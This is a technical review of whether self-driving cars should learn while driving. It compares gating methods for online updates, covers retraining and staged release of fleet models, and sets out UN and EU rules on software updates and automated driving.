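Whether a model may learn while it drives can differ between tasks within one car, such as estimating how well the tyres grip the road and deciding whether to drive between traffic cones.

1. **How much harm could a wrong update do before something corrects it?** If the grip estimate is too high, the car may brake too late, but engineers can cap the estimate at a cautious value. A wrong update about cones could send the car into a construction crew.
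2. **Does reliable feedback arrive quickly?** Wheel slip during braking can reveal an error in the grip estimate almost at once. A car that crosses an empty closed lane may get no sign that it did anything wrong.
3. **Can engineers test the whole permitted range in advance?** They can test the brakes with grip estimates from ice to dry asphalt. They can't test every combination of thousands of network parameters.
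4. **Is the cause specific to one car?** Worn tyres are, so the car has to measure them itself. All the cars need the same understanding of cones, so the developer can retrain the model once for the whole fleet.
5. **Would a restriction be enough until the next release?** The operator can keep cars away from known closures. It can't plan around every patch of ice.
6. **Can investigators recover the exact model that was driving?** For the grip estimate, the car needs to log only one extra number. If the model that interprets cones changes during the drive, they need its parameters from the moment the car entered the lane.

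## Gating online updates: methods and test results

If a car is going to learn on the road, its developers can install a check, or gate, at three points:

- A gate on acting determines whether the learner may drive now. If it may not, a supervisor takes over.
- A gate on learning determines whether an experience may change the model. For example, it could reject a correction that the supervisor made while mud covered the camera.
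- A gate on adoption determines whether the changed model may take control. For example, the new version might first have to pass 1,000 simulated scenarios.

Each gate protects against a different error. If a car had only a gate on acting, it could get through its first roundabout safely under a supervisor, learn the wrong behavior from it, and crash at the next one.

### Asking for help when the models disagree

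AdaRIP is the learning version of the ensemble planner that Filos and colleagues tested on roundabouts. Its gate on acting is the disagreement between the networks. At each planning step, the software does the following:

1. It chooses the best plan under the worst-case or averaging rule.
2. It measures how much the networks disagree about that plan.
3. If the disagreement is below a threshold, the car follows the plan.
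4. If it is above the threshold, the software asks the supervisor for a plan, and the car follows that one.
5. The software stores the scene and the supervisor's plan, then updates the networks on the stored examples.

Only the supervisor's plans enter the store, so the threshold also controls what the networks can learn from. The updated networks choose the very next plan, with no check before they are put into use.

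Filos and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation data to give a chosen miss rate. But each update changes how much the networks disagree, so the same threshold may give a different miss rate after many updates. An update could also teach all the networks the same wrong plan, which would lower their disagreement and stop the car from requesting help.

The researchers tested AdaRIP in the CARLA simulator, on the tasks where the planner without learning did worst. The success rate rose as the supervisor supplied more demonstrations, but they show this only in a plot, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other methods. The supervisor was the simulator's autopilot, which could respond at once. A human driver would be slower, and if the driver needed four seconds, a car at 44 mph would travel about 79 metres before the response.

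Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs a lot of data and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. They leave both problems to future work. Forgetting is likely because the published algorithm updates the networks only on the stored corrections. If most of these come from roundabouts, nothing in the update preserves the car's behaviour at ordinary crossroads.

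### Using the learner only where it beats a baseline

With AdaRIP, the learner drives unless the gate stops it. Confidence-aware reinforcement learning reverses this default. In the version described in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the policy, which is the part of the software that chooses the car's actions, is normally rule-based. A learned policy takes over only if the rule-based policy seems to be in difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high.

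In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to a policy that keeps learning from data the car collects while driving. They report that the combined system matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of learning.

The decision to switch from a baseline to a learned policy should depend on confidence as well as average performance. Suppose the baseline scores 70 points in a certain kind of left turn, and the learned policy averages 80 over five trials, with a standard deviation of 20. A 95% lower limit on the learned policy's true average is about 61, below the baseline's 70, so the baseline should keep driving. After 50 trials with the same average and standard deviation, the lower limit is about 75, and the learned policy can take over. *Identify, Estimate and Bound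 the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a related method that uses an ensemble of value networks, which predict future reward, to estimate whether the learned policy beats the baseline.

This comparison decides which policy drives. It is also a kind of gate on adoption, since a changed policy gets control only where the evidence favours it. The default is safer than AdaRIP's because the baseline drives when the car has little data about a situation.

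The method has two weaknesses. First, the estimate requires outcomes of the learned policy's actions. If the baseline always drives in a given situation, the car never collects those outcomes, so someone has to try the actions elsewhere, preferably in simulation. Second, a policy that is no worse than the baseline can still be unsafe. If the baseline would hit a pickup being towed backwards, a learned policy that also hits it satisfies the guarantee.

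### Predicted danger and a moving threshold

SAGE, which Hu and colleagues published in August 2026, combines predicted danger with uncertainty. An ensemble of networks predicts what will happen if the car takes its intended action, and the software computes

F = βc + (1 − β)σ,

where c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ is the uncertainty of the predictions, and β sets the balance between them. The supervisor takes over if F exceeds the threshold

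τ = τ_max − ρ(τ_max − τ_min).

ρ rises from 0 towards 1 as the latest prediction error grows relative to recent ones, so the threshold falls when the car's predictions have been poor. For example, suppose β is 0.5, c is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, which makes F 0.3, and the threshold ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. On a familiar road with ρ at 0.1, the threshold is 0.56, which is above F, and the learner keeps driving. If the predictions start to fail and ρ rises to 0.9, the threshold drops below F to 0.24 and the supervisor takes over. The supervisor then keeps control for a short time to avoid switching back and forth.

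A prediction error can't trigger a takeover by itself. If F were 0.15 in this example, the learner would keep driving however wrong its predictions had been. The uncertainty term can also miss disagreement between the networks, because σ is the average of their own uncertainty estimates. Suppose one network predicts that a van will be 5 metres ahead and another predicts 15 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Their average uncertainty is 0.2 metres, although they disagree by 10 metres. AdaRIP's score measures disagreement directly and would be high if the networks' ratings of the car's plan differed this much.

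SAGE has no strict gate on learning. It applies reinforcement learning to all its driving, and during takeovers it also imitates the supervisor. Each of the supervisor's actions gets the weight

w = exp(Q_supervisor − Q_learner),

where the two Q values are the estimated long-term rewards of the supervisor's action and of the learner's own. An action that seems better by 1 gets a weight of 2.7, and one that seems worse by 1 gets 0.37. This reduces the influence of a bad supervisor, but the estimates come from the learner's own value networks, which are probably least reliable in the scenes where it needed help.

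For their main test, Hu and colleagues took 500 short scenarios from Waymo's recorded drives and made the other vehicles behave more dangerously, for example by cutting in suddenly. They trained on 400 scenarios and tested on the other 100.

| Method | Collisions, ordinary test scenarios | Collisions, adversarial test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| Earlier method that also predicts danger | 12.4% | 29.0% |
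| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE cut collisions in the adversarial scenarios by about 70%. The policies were tested after training, so these results don't include collisions during training. A policy that collides in 8.8% of ordinary scenarios is also far from ready for public roads.

In another test, the car drove one simulated route for 1,000 episodes, then switched to a new route with different roads and added vehicles such as buses and fire engines. Takeovers increased after the switch and then declined. SAGE's success rate fell less than those of the other two methods and recovered faster. But the researchers had already trained the supervisor policy on the new route, so the test shows only that SAGE can learn from a supervisor with that training. The harder problem for a deployed car is a scene that is new to both SAGE and the supervisor, and this test didn't cover it.

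Hu and colleagues also tested a small robot on four indoor courses, where it reached the goal in all 80 runs at average speeds below 0.5 metres per second. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. On one course, an obstacle kept moving across the robot's path. The supervisor stopped abruptly, but over nine rounds of driving and retraining the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle instead, which shows that a learner can improve on its supervisor. Hu and colleagues caution that F may be badly calibrated when sensors degrade or a scene is highly unusual, which could make takeovers late or unnecessary.

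### Certifying every action

SAGE checks whether the learner should be driving. A stricter gate checks each action before the vehicle carries it out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, describe such a system, SOAR-Flow, which they published in October 2026:

1. The learned policy proposes a target position a few metres ahead.
2. A controller uses a model of the vehicle's motion to predict the path to that target.
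3. The controller accepts the target if the path stays clear of obstacles and ends in a state from which a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe.
4. Otherwise, it looks for a corrected target that passes the same check, such as one that leads around the obstacle.
5. The vehicle carries out the first control command, and the process starts again.

To keep the path clear, the controller limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. Let h be the distance to an obstacle minus the minimum allowed distance. The controller requires

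h(next step) ≥ r × h(now),

where r is a constant between 0 and 1. With r = 0.9 and a margin of 1 metre, the next margin must be at least 0.9 metres, so the controller would reject a target that cut it to 0.5. If the predictions are exact, the margin never becomes negative.

Real vehicles don't follow predictions exactly. Li and colleagues prove that if the margin can fall short of the rule's requirement by up to e at each step, it can eventually fall to −e/(1 − r). With e = 5 centimetres and r = 0.9, that is half a metre inside the minimum distance, so the engineers would need to add half a metre to the minimum. The proof assumes that the controller can always find an acceptable action. It covers only the moments when the controller checks the margin, and it doesn't cover obstacles that the sensors miss.

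Even a controller that prevents every collision would not ensure that the policy learns to drive safely. If the controller always steers around obstacles, the policy may keep proposing to drive straight at them and still collect its reward. In Li and colleagues' simulations, with safety corrections switched off, the policy completed 70% of its runs safely before online learning, but only 42% after learning online from task rewards alone. With corrections switched on, the share of its actions that needed correcting rose from 3% to 37%.

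SOAR-Flow addresses this mainly by training the policy to propose the corrected action itself and by training another network to predict how often the controller will have to intervene later. The policy then learns to avoid actions that lead to interventions, such as approaching a gap too fast. The full system completed all its simulated runs safely with corrections turned off, and only 0.7% of its actions needed correcting when they were on. However, the researchers used the same 20 road layouts for online learning and for this evaluation, so the results are little evidence of how the system would perform on new layouts.

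Their test on a small ground vehicle is more informative about that. A person first drove it around an obstacle 24 times, 12 on each side. The vehicle then learned online on two tasks, one with a familiar route blocked and one with a figure-of-eight around two obstacles. Finally, the researchers froze the policy and tested it on a bend with two obstacles, a layout they had not used for training or tuning.

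| Policy | Safe runs on the new layout |
|---|---|
| SOAR-Flow, frozen after online learning | 19 of 20 |
| Another online learning method | 18 of 20 |
| Fixed safety controller | 17 of 20 |
| Policy before online learning | 11 of 20 |

Both online methods clearly improved on the starting policy, but 20 runs are too few to rank the top three. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. The fixed controller's three failures, one of which involved hitting the second obstacle, are also worrying because SOAR-Flow relies on the same kind of controller for protection. Its guarantee evidently depends on assumptions that don't always hold on a real vehicle.

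The final test resembles a gate on adoption because the researchers froze the policy before testing it on something new. During learning, however, each updated policy took control without such a test, and the controller was the only safeguard.

### Updating at every step

The recurrent method that Lemmel and colleagues published in February 2026 has no automatic gate. In the test with the 1:10-scale car, a human operator watched and steered the car back when it strayed too far from the line. There was no other gate on the car's actions, and nothing checked the updates before they took effect.

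Most of the policies got worse at first, then improved beyond their starting level. The researchers attribute the initial decline to the value network, which started from random parameters and had to learn which outcomes were good while the policy was already learning from the network's estimates.

The researchers also changed the car's steering by 0.1 radians, about 19% of its range, during three runs. In one run, sunlight also disturbed the camera. The table gives the total reward per lap.

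| Run | Before the change | First full lap after it | Best lap after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1,901 | −4,854 | −1,708 |
| Steering | 2,418 | −2,376 | −1,064 |
| Steering and sunlight | 1,779 | −1,307 | −938 |

These figures show only a partial recovery, since the best laps after the change were still much worse than the laps before it. Lemmel and colleagues nevertheless describe the rewards as returning to levels comparable to the initial ones. An engineer who knew the steering was off by 0.1 radians could have corrected it with a single number, which supports limiting online learning to a few measurable quantities where possible.

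In simulation, badly chosen settings caused a slower failure. As long as results were worse than expected, the updates made the car's actions more random. The car braked more and more often until it stood still. On a motorway, that could cause a crash without the car making a sudden mistake. The method penalizes moving the parameters away from their original values, which discourages large changes but doesn't prevent them. Lemmel and colleagues "strongly discourage" using the method for safety-critical tasks such as steering vehicles carrying people.

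### Adding corrections to a frozen policy

Policy editing sounds like online learning, but the version that Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, published in November changes no parameters on the road. The original policy stays frozen. Before deployment, the developers train a separate network to add corrections to its output. On the road, the software only switches these corrections on and off:

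action = original action + g × correction,

where g is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed.

Two more networks control the gate. One estimates whether the car will stay safe if the original policy keeps driving, and the other estimates whether the corrections could bring the car back to a state the original policy can handle. The gate opens if the safety estimate drops below 0.3 and the recovery estimate is at least 0.1. It closes when the safety estimate rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents rapid switching.

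Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban drives. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that retrained the whole policy on the same unsafe training scenarios.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios kept safe | Total safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 1,464 (86%) |
| With added corrections | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) | 1,568 (92%) |
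| Fully retrained | 111 of 244 (45.5%) | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) | 982 (57%) |

Retraining repaired almost as many failures but also caused forgetting. It made 593 previously safe scenarios unsafe, so the new policy was much worse overall than the old one. The test was unfavourable to retraining, though, because the developers retrained only on scenarios in which the original policy had failed. Normally, they would also include ordinary driving to preserve old skills.

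Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents under the original policy. However, the corrections also made 13 scenarios unsafe. Counting these, the number of unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, or by about 43%.

One of their examples shows that the definition of safety matters too. The car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle entered its path from the side. The original policy kept braking, and the vehicles collided. The corrected policy accelerated, clearing the other vehicle by about half a metre. It is unclear whether the car crossed on red. The method counts a scenario as unsafe only if the car collides or leaves the drivable area, so its training didn't directly discourage running the light. The other vehicle also followed its recorded path and could not react to the car speeding up.

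Guan and Li prove that the method keeps the car safe as long as the car stays in states that the original policy can handle or the corrections can recover from. But the proof assumes exact knowledge of those states and a perfectly predictable world, while a real car would have to rely on the networks' estimates.

Developers can test the correction network before release and know that nothing will change afterwards. The method suits a known fault better than a new one, because a fleet that encounters something the corrections don't cover has to wait for the next release.

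### Adapting perception without labels

The methods described so far learn from rewards, supervisors or simulated failures. Test-time adaptation updates a perception network during use, without anyone to label the camera images, so it needs a substitute for correct labels.

A common substitute is the network's own confidence. The software measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k, and then adjusts some parameters to reduce it. Suppose the network sees a shape in fog and gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.4. The entropy is 0.67. An update that raises "cyclist" to 0.9 cuts it to 0.33. If the shape really is a cyclist, the update has probably helped the network adapt to fog. If it is a pedestrian, the update has strengthened the mistake, and the next foggy pedestrian is more likely to get the wrong label.

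Minimizing entropy can also make the network collapse. Entropy is lowest when the network is completely certain, which it can achieve by giving every object the same label. A partial collapse, in which the network gradually stops using a label such as "cyclist", is harder to notice. Training the network to match a slowly updated copy of itself can also let errors build up, as it did in the long test by Sójka and colleagues.

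Developers have several ways to limit the damage:

- A filter acts as a gate on learning. If it allowed updates only from predictions with an entropy below 0.4, it would reject the uncertain cyclist above. It would still accept a pedestrian whom the network labelled "cyclist" with a probability of 0.95.
- A reset restores the approved parameters, for example after every trip. This limits how long errors can accumulate, but it also throws away useful adaptation, so a car in fog has to start again.
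- A frozen reference network, which Sójka and colleagues used successfully, stops the target from drifting.
- A check on the labels can trigger an early reset. If 10% of detected objects in a busy district are normally pedestrians and the adapted network finds none for ten minutes, something is probably wrong.

The alarm for unfamiliar scenes should use a frozen copy of the network, so that updates can't silence it. The drawback is the computing time for a second network.

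None of these measures tests the adapted network before its labels reach the planner.

### Which gates each method has

| Method | Gate on acting | Gate on learning | Gate on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRIP | Disagreement between networks | Only the supervisor's plans | None |
| Confidence-aware reinforcement learning | Learner must be likely to beat the baseline | None described | The same comparison, for each situation |
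| SAGE | Predicted danger and uncertainty | None, though it imitates only during takeovers | None |
| SOAR-Flow | Controller checks every action | None, though corrections get special treatment | None during learning; final policy frozen for a new test |
| Recurrent online learning | Human operator | None | None |
| Policy editing | Estimates of safety and recovery | No learning on the road | Developers can test everything before release |
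| Test-time adaptation | Usually none | Sometimes a confidence filter | None, but resets can undo changes |

Most of this research focuses on gating the model's actions. That makes sense for experiments, where the immediate problem is preventing the next crash. For a fleet, adopting updates without a gate is at least as serious a problem, because a bad update may affect every later drive.

### Errors that get past the gates

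A gate on acting fails if the software is confidently wrong. In Guan and Li's test, the corrections never switched on in about 42 of the 244 scenarios the original policy handled unsafely. The networks must have rated those situations as either safe enough or beyond recovery. Better thresholds might catch some of these cases, but not dangers the networks don't detect at all. Those still require a separate lidar-based collision check.

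A correct alarm is useless if the supervisor responds too late. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking at a phone. Better learning could make this worse, because a person who intervenes once a month has less reason to stay alert than one who intervenes every hour. A rule-based supervisor doesn't have lapses of attention, but it has to handle the scenes that the learner can't handle. If developers had a controller that could do that everywhere, they would need the learner only for comfort and efficiency.

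A late takeover can also produce misleading training data. If the supervisor grabs the wheel half a second before a collision and swerves, the car may learn to swerve when it should learn to slow down five seconds earlier. A gate on learning could reject such examples or send them to engineers for review. Li and colleagues partly address this by predicting later interventions, which encourages the policy to act sooner.

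To detect forgetting, developers have to test old skills after teaching new ones. Li and colleagues did this on a small scale by testing each saved version of the policy on both of the vehicle's learning tasks. Hu and colleagues don't report returning SAGE to the first route after it had learned the second, so their test doesn't show whether it could still drive the first.

Slow drift is harder to detect because each update lowers performance only slightly. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of test scenarios, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. After 50 updates, the rate is 90%, and the policy fails twice as often as before. Engineers would need to test each version on about 590,000 independent scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting one such drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would need only about 340 scenarios per version to detect the full drop from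 95% to 90% with the same error rates.

A gate on adoption should therefore compare each new version with the last fully approved one, rather than the one just before it, and limit the total change since that approval. A rule that limits only the size of each update would allow any amount of drift if it happened slowly enough.

### Tests on real vehicles

None of these experiments provides clear evidence that a car can safely change its driving policy among the public.

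Filos and colleagues tested AdaRIP in a simulator, and Guan and Li tested policy editing on simulated versions of recorded drives. The physical tests of SAGE, SOAR-Flow and recurrent learning used an indoor robot, a small ground vehicle on obstacle courses and a 1:10-scale car.

The closest example is the confidence-aware system by Cao, Jiang and colleagues, which ran on an experimental vehicle at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. It is unclear whether the vehicle drove in ordinary traffic there, and whether its policy changed during the drives.

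According to Osborne Clarke's *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*, the company Wayve taught a real car to follow a lane in an earlier experiment. The car learned by trial and error as it drove, taking 15 to 20 minutes with a single camera and a safety driver. Following a lane is much simpler than driving in traffic. The feedback is almost immediate and a driver who is watching closely can correct a mistake before it matters, whereas a driverless taxi in a city has neither advantage.

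## Approving and releasing a retrained model

If a developer keeps its model frozen on the road, every correction needs a new release. Suppose one of 4,000 driverless cars comes up behind a pickup that a tow truck is pulling backwards, like the one two Waymo cars hit in 2023. The car wrongly predicts the pickup's movement several times in a row, so a monitor raises an alarm, and the car slows down and passes safely. The developer now has one recording of a problem and must decide whether to change the software in all 4,000 cars.

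### From one alarm to a training set

Engineers first decide what to log. The recording should begin well before the alarm, because a monitor that accumulates errors responds late. It should also include the car's forecasts, its plan, the detector's score and the exact software version, which engineers need to reproduce what happened. Storage limits what the fleet can keep. If each car in a fleet of 4,000 raises five alarms an hour for ten hours and each recording takes 30 gigabytes, the fleet produces 6 petabytes a day. The cars could upload a short summary of each alarm and send the full recording only on request, but a car may overwrite the data before the request arrives.

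The legal minimum for recording events is not enough for this purpose. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which sets the EU's approval requirements for fully automated vehicles, requires a car to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres, fallback stops and requests to a remote operator. The required events do not include an alarm that only makes the car slow down.

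Engineers then decide whether the scene is a new type of failure. They can replay it in simulation with the alarm switched off to see whether the car would have hit the pickup. If it would have, they compare the scene with known failures. A badly chosen category can cause problems in the later steps. The category "towed vehicles" is too broad, because most towed vehicles face forwards and the model already handles those. A retrained model could score well on that category and still hit the next pickup towed backwards. "White pickups towed backwards at night" is so narrow that the engineers may never find a second example.

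Some failures may not justify a change. In May 2026, the European Commission and its Joint Research Centre proposed guidance on such decisions for the new UN rules on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that indexes papers on vehicle regulation. Manufacturers would analyse every occurrence after deployment, but weigh its consequences against the effects of a change before deciding what to correct. Weighing the two is reasonable because any change can introduce new faults, but a developer could also use it as an excuse to put off an expensive fix.

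To retrain the model, the engineers need to search the fleet's old recordings for more examples. Searching with the driving model's own features may fail for the same reason the model did. If the network never learned which way a towed vehicle faces, its features won't separate pickups towed backwards from other towed vehicles. A search for vehicles traveling rear end first would find them, along with many cars that are reversing.

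If ten cars recorded the same pickup, the engineers should put all ten recordings in the training set or all ten in the test set. Otherwise, the model may pass the test by recognizing that particular pickup.

Part of the labelling is automatic, since the recording shows where the pickup went next, but people still have to decide whether the pickup and the tow truck are one object or two. If half the labellers draw one box and half draw two, the network gets contradictory examples. The recording doesn't show what the car should have done, so the developer needs a written rule on when to follow a tow truck and when to overtake it. If two people label some of the same scenes independently, the developer can see how often they interpret the rule differently.

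### Finding the scenes that raised no alarm

A training set that contains only scenes the detector flagged leaves out the ones it missed. Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 pickups towed backwards in a year, and the detector flags 700. The other 300 may have something in common, such as being dark-coloured or partly hidden by the tow truck. Retraining on the 700 improves the model on the kinds of scenes the detector already flags, but may do little for the kinds it misses. A test set built from the same log would also make the detector look perfect, because it would contain only scenes the detector had flagged.

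Choosing which moments to review by the detector's score would bias the sample, so the developer picks them at random from ordinary driving and checks whether the car's forecast and plan were good. Checking is easier after the drive than during it, because the recording shows what happened next and a slower, larger model can examine it.

Missed failures are hard to find because they are rare. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day produces 14.4 million ten-second clips daily. If 100 of them contain a failure that raised no alarm, checking 10,000 random clips a day would find about one such failure every two weeks.

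Engineers can speed this up by checking more of the clips that look risky for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as hard braking or a remote agent stepping in. The European Commission has tested two possible signals on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a collection of recorded drives. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision at current speeds did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Neither signal would reveal a car crossing an empty closed lane.

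If the engineers check some kinds of clips at a higher rate than others, they have to weight the results. Suppose they check one in 10 risky clips and find 5 missed failures, then check one in 1,000 ordinary clips and find 2. The estimated total number of missed failures is 5 × 10 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,050. This estimate is very rough because almost all of it comes from two clips. The 95% interval for the ordinary clips alone runs from about 240 to 7,200.

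Reports from passengers, police and road crews can include failures that both the alarm and the sampling missed, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

### Retraining and regression tests

Engineers train the new version offline on the new examples and a large share of ordinary driving data. Including ordinary driving helps prevent the forgetting that Guan and Li found when they retrained only on failures.

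Before releasing a retrained model, the developer has to decide whether it is better overall and whether it has lost any old skill. The best evidence comes from running the old and new versions on the same scenarios. Suppose the old version fails 200 out of 10,000 and the new one fails 180. That net drop of 20 could consist of 60 repaired failures and 40 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The engineers should examine each of the 40 new failures, because one of them could involve a pedestrian at a crossing.

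Repeated testing can also produce a false pass. If a developer tries 20 versions that are no better than the old one, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping back a final set of scenarios and using it only once.

The detector also needs a new test, because retraining changes the features it may rely on. A more serious mistake would be to add the towed pickups to the detector's library of familiar scenes before tests show that the new model can handle them. The alarm would then stop even if the model still mispredicted where the pickups would go, leaving the car worse off than before.

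### What shadow mode can and cannot show

In shadow mode, the new model runs on live data in cars that the old model is still driving. The developer checks whether the software runs fast enough on the car's computer, how often it raises alarms, and where the new model's plans differ from the old model's. These results help the developer decide whether the new model is ready to control a few cars. Shadow mode also exposes the new model to current weather and roadworks that the test set may lack. However, the car needs enough computing power to run both models.

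People have to review the cases where the new model's output differs from the old model's, because some of those differences are corrections. For example, if the old model made errors when the car was behind a pickup being towed backwards, the new model's output should differ there. A developer who scores the new model by how closely it matches the old one will favour a model that repeats the old mistakes.

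Shadow mode cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the new model's actions. Suppose the old model waits to merge and the new one would have pulled into a gap in front of a van. The recording shows the van closing the gap, but the van's driver had no reason to slow down for a car that was waiting. If the new model had been driving, the van might have let it in or hit it. In symbols, the recording provides examples of

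P(next scene | current scene, old model's action),

but the developer needs to know

P(next scene | current scene, new model's action).

The two are the same only where the models choose the same action.

Small errors also can't build up in shadow mode, because each new plan starts from wherever the old model has put the car. A new model that drifts 5 centimetres to the left every second could be half a metre off after ten seconds on the road, but in shadow mode the error never looks larger than a few centimetres.

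Simulation can fill part of this gap. The engineers can start a simulation at each point of disagreement, let the new model drive, and have the other vehicles respond. The result depends on how realistic those responses are, and drivers' reactions are hardest to simulate in unusual scenes. For the towed pickup, a test on a closed track with a real tow truck would provide better evidence.

### Releasing to a few cars first

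After shadow mode, the developer lets the new version drive a few cars and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Releasing in stages limits how many people a bad version can endanger, but an early stage covers too few miles to reveal rare faults. The table shows a hypothetical update that introduces a dangerous mistake occurring once every million miles. Each car is assumed to drive 250 miles a day, and each stage to last two weeks.

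| Cars with the new version | Miles in two weeks | Chance of seeing the mistake at least once | What a stage without any dangerous mistake would show, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 140,000 | 13% | Fewer than one per 47,000 miles |
| 400 | 1.4 million | 75% | Fewer than one per 470,000 miles |
| 4,000 | 14 million | Almost 100% | Fewer than one per 4.7 million miles |

The first stage will probably miss this mistake, although it would happen about once a day across the whole fleet. It may not test the repair either, because if the cars meet a pickup towed backwards once every 500,000 miles, there is only about a 24% chance that any of the 40 cars will meet one in two weeks. The evidence that the repair works therefore has to come mainly from simulation and track tests.

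The choice of cars also matters, because a trial on forty cars in dry, sunny suburbs would show little about how the new version handles rain or city centres. Randomly assigning the new version to some cars in each area, and leaving the old version in the others, makes the comparison fairer because both groups meet similar traffic.

The developer should decide in advance which events will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. Otherwise, a team under pressure to finish may dismiss each bad event as a coincidence.

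The developer also needs a way to return to the previous version if the new one fails. The simplest way is to store the old version in the car, but the car must restore the model, detector and threshold together, because an old threshold applied to a new detector could suppress most alarms. Going back also restores the old fault, so the developer may have to restrict where the cars drive until it has a better version. For example, it could keep them off busy roads if the old model can't cope with towed vehicles.

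### The new UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, makes rules under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, national authorities approve vehicle types before sale and recognize one another's approvals. Under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China, the forum writes global technical regulations that each country considers adding to its own law.

The forum approved matching rules for automated driving under both treaties in June 2026. Global technical regulation 26 passed on 24 June by a consensus vote that included the United States, China and the EU, according to *ADS* (2026) from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum. UN Regulation 185, its counterpart under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to that treaty's members on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The earliest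 it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, much later than the "roughly one month" predicted in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

Under the new rules, according to UN News, a manufacturer must:

- run an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life;
- demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- monitor and report how it performs on the road;
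- install a recorder for safety-relevant data.

The demonstration takes the form of a safety case. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. After retraining a model, the manufacturer therefore has to show that its safety argument still holds, rather than repeat a single official test. This approach allows for unusual scenes that a fixed test would leave out, but it also leaves more to the assessors' judgment.

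The rules also require a fallback to a mitigated risk condition when the car can't continue safely, but some details are unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a Canadian proposal from September 2026 to name the possible resting positions, such as stopped in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. A British paper from the same month discusses reasons for a fallback, including collisions, faults and leaving the operational design domain. An unfamiliar scene inside that domain may not involve any of these, so a developer should state in its safety case how the car will respond to one.

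### Software updates in UN and EU law

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs vehicle software updates. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing them, and the certificate lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the change affects anything the authorities approved. If so, it needs an extended or new approval before releasing the update. An identification number links the approved software to the vehicles that carry it.

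For updates sent over the air, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if installation fails. This covers an interrupted download, but not a model that installs correctly and drives badly. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission suggested adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures to the new UN rules.

The EU's 2022 regulation requires automated driving systems to support software updates, and manufacturers must show that they manage those updates in line with Regulation 156. Manufacturers must also have processes to keep the system safe throughout its life, including when sensors wear out or new traffic scenarios appear. Retraining a model to handle towed pickups is an example of such a process.

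The EU's fallback requirements fit mechanical faults better than unfamiliar scenes. The car should stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 44 mph takes about 48 metres. The car may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Unlike a repaired sensor, a scene that the car misinterpreted is hard for it to check, because it can't easily tell whether its new interpretation is correct.

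The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends these rules mainly for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. It is a step towards approving such cars without the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. It also requires a process for assessing planned changes to the area where the parking system operates, but this process does not cover changes to the model.

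### Whether the rules allow learning in use

Regulation 156 doesn't mention machine learning. It defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. This covers a retrained model that the developer sends to its cars. A car that changes its own parameters receives no package, so one could argue that the regulation doesn't apply. One could also argue that every change creates a new version, in which case a model that updates ten times a second would need more assessments than anyone could carry out.

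The EU's performance requirements don't ban learning in use either, but one of them makes it difficult. For every recorded event, investigators must be able to identify the software present at the time. If each car had changed its own parameters, a version number would not be enough, and the developer would have to log those changes too.

The question has come up at the UN forum for years. In a discussion of Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), an expert from CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, raised continuous learning in individual vehicles, rather than across a whole fleet, as an issue for regulators.

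UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records a stricter position from the carmakers' association OICA. In September 2022, OICA's expert supported the view that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union added that developers would need to freeze and test such software first. Both experts were giving views in a debate, and these views are not binding.

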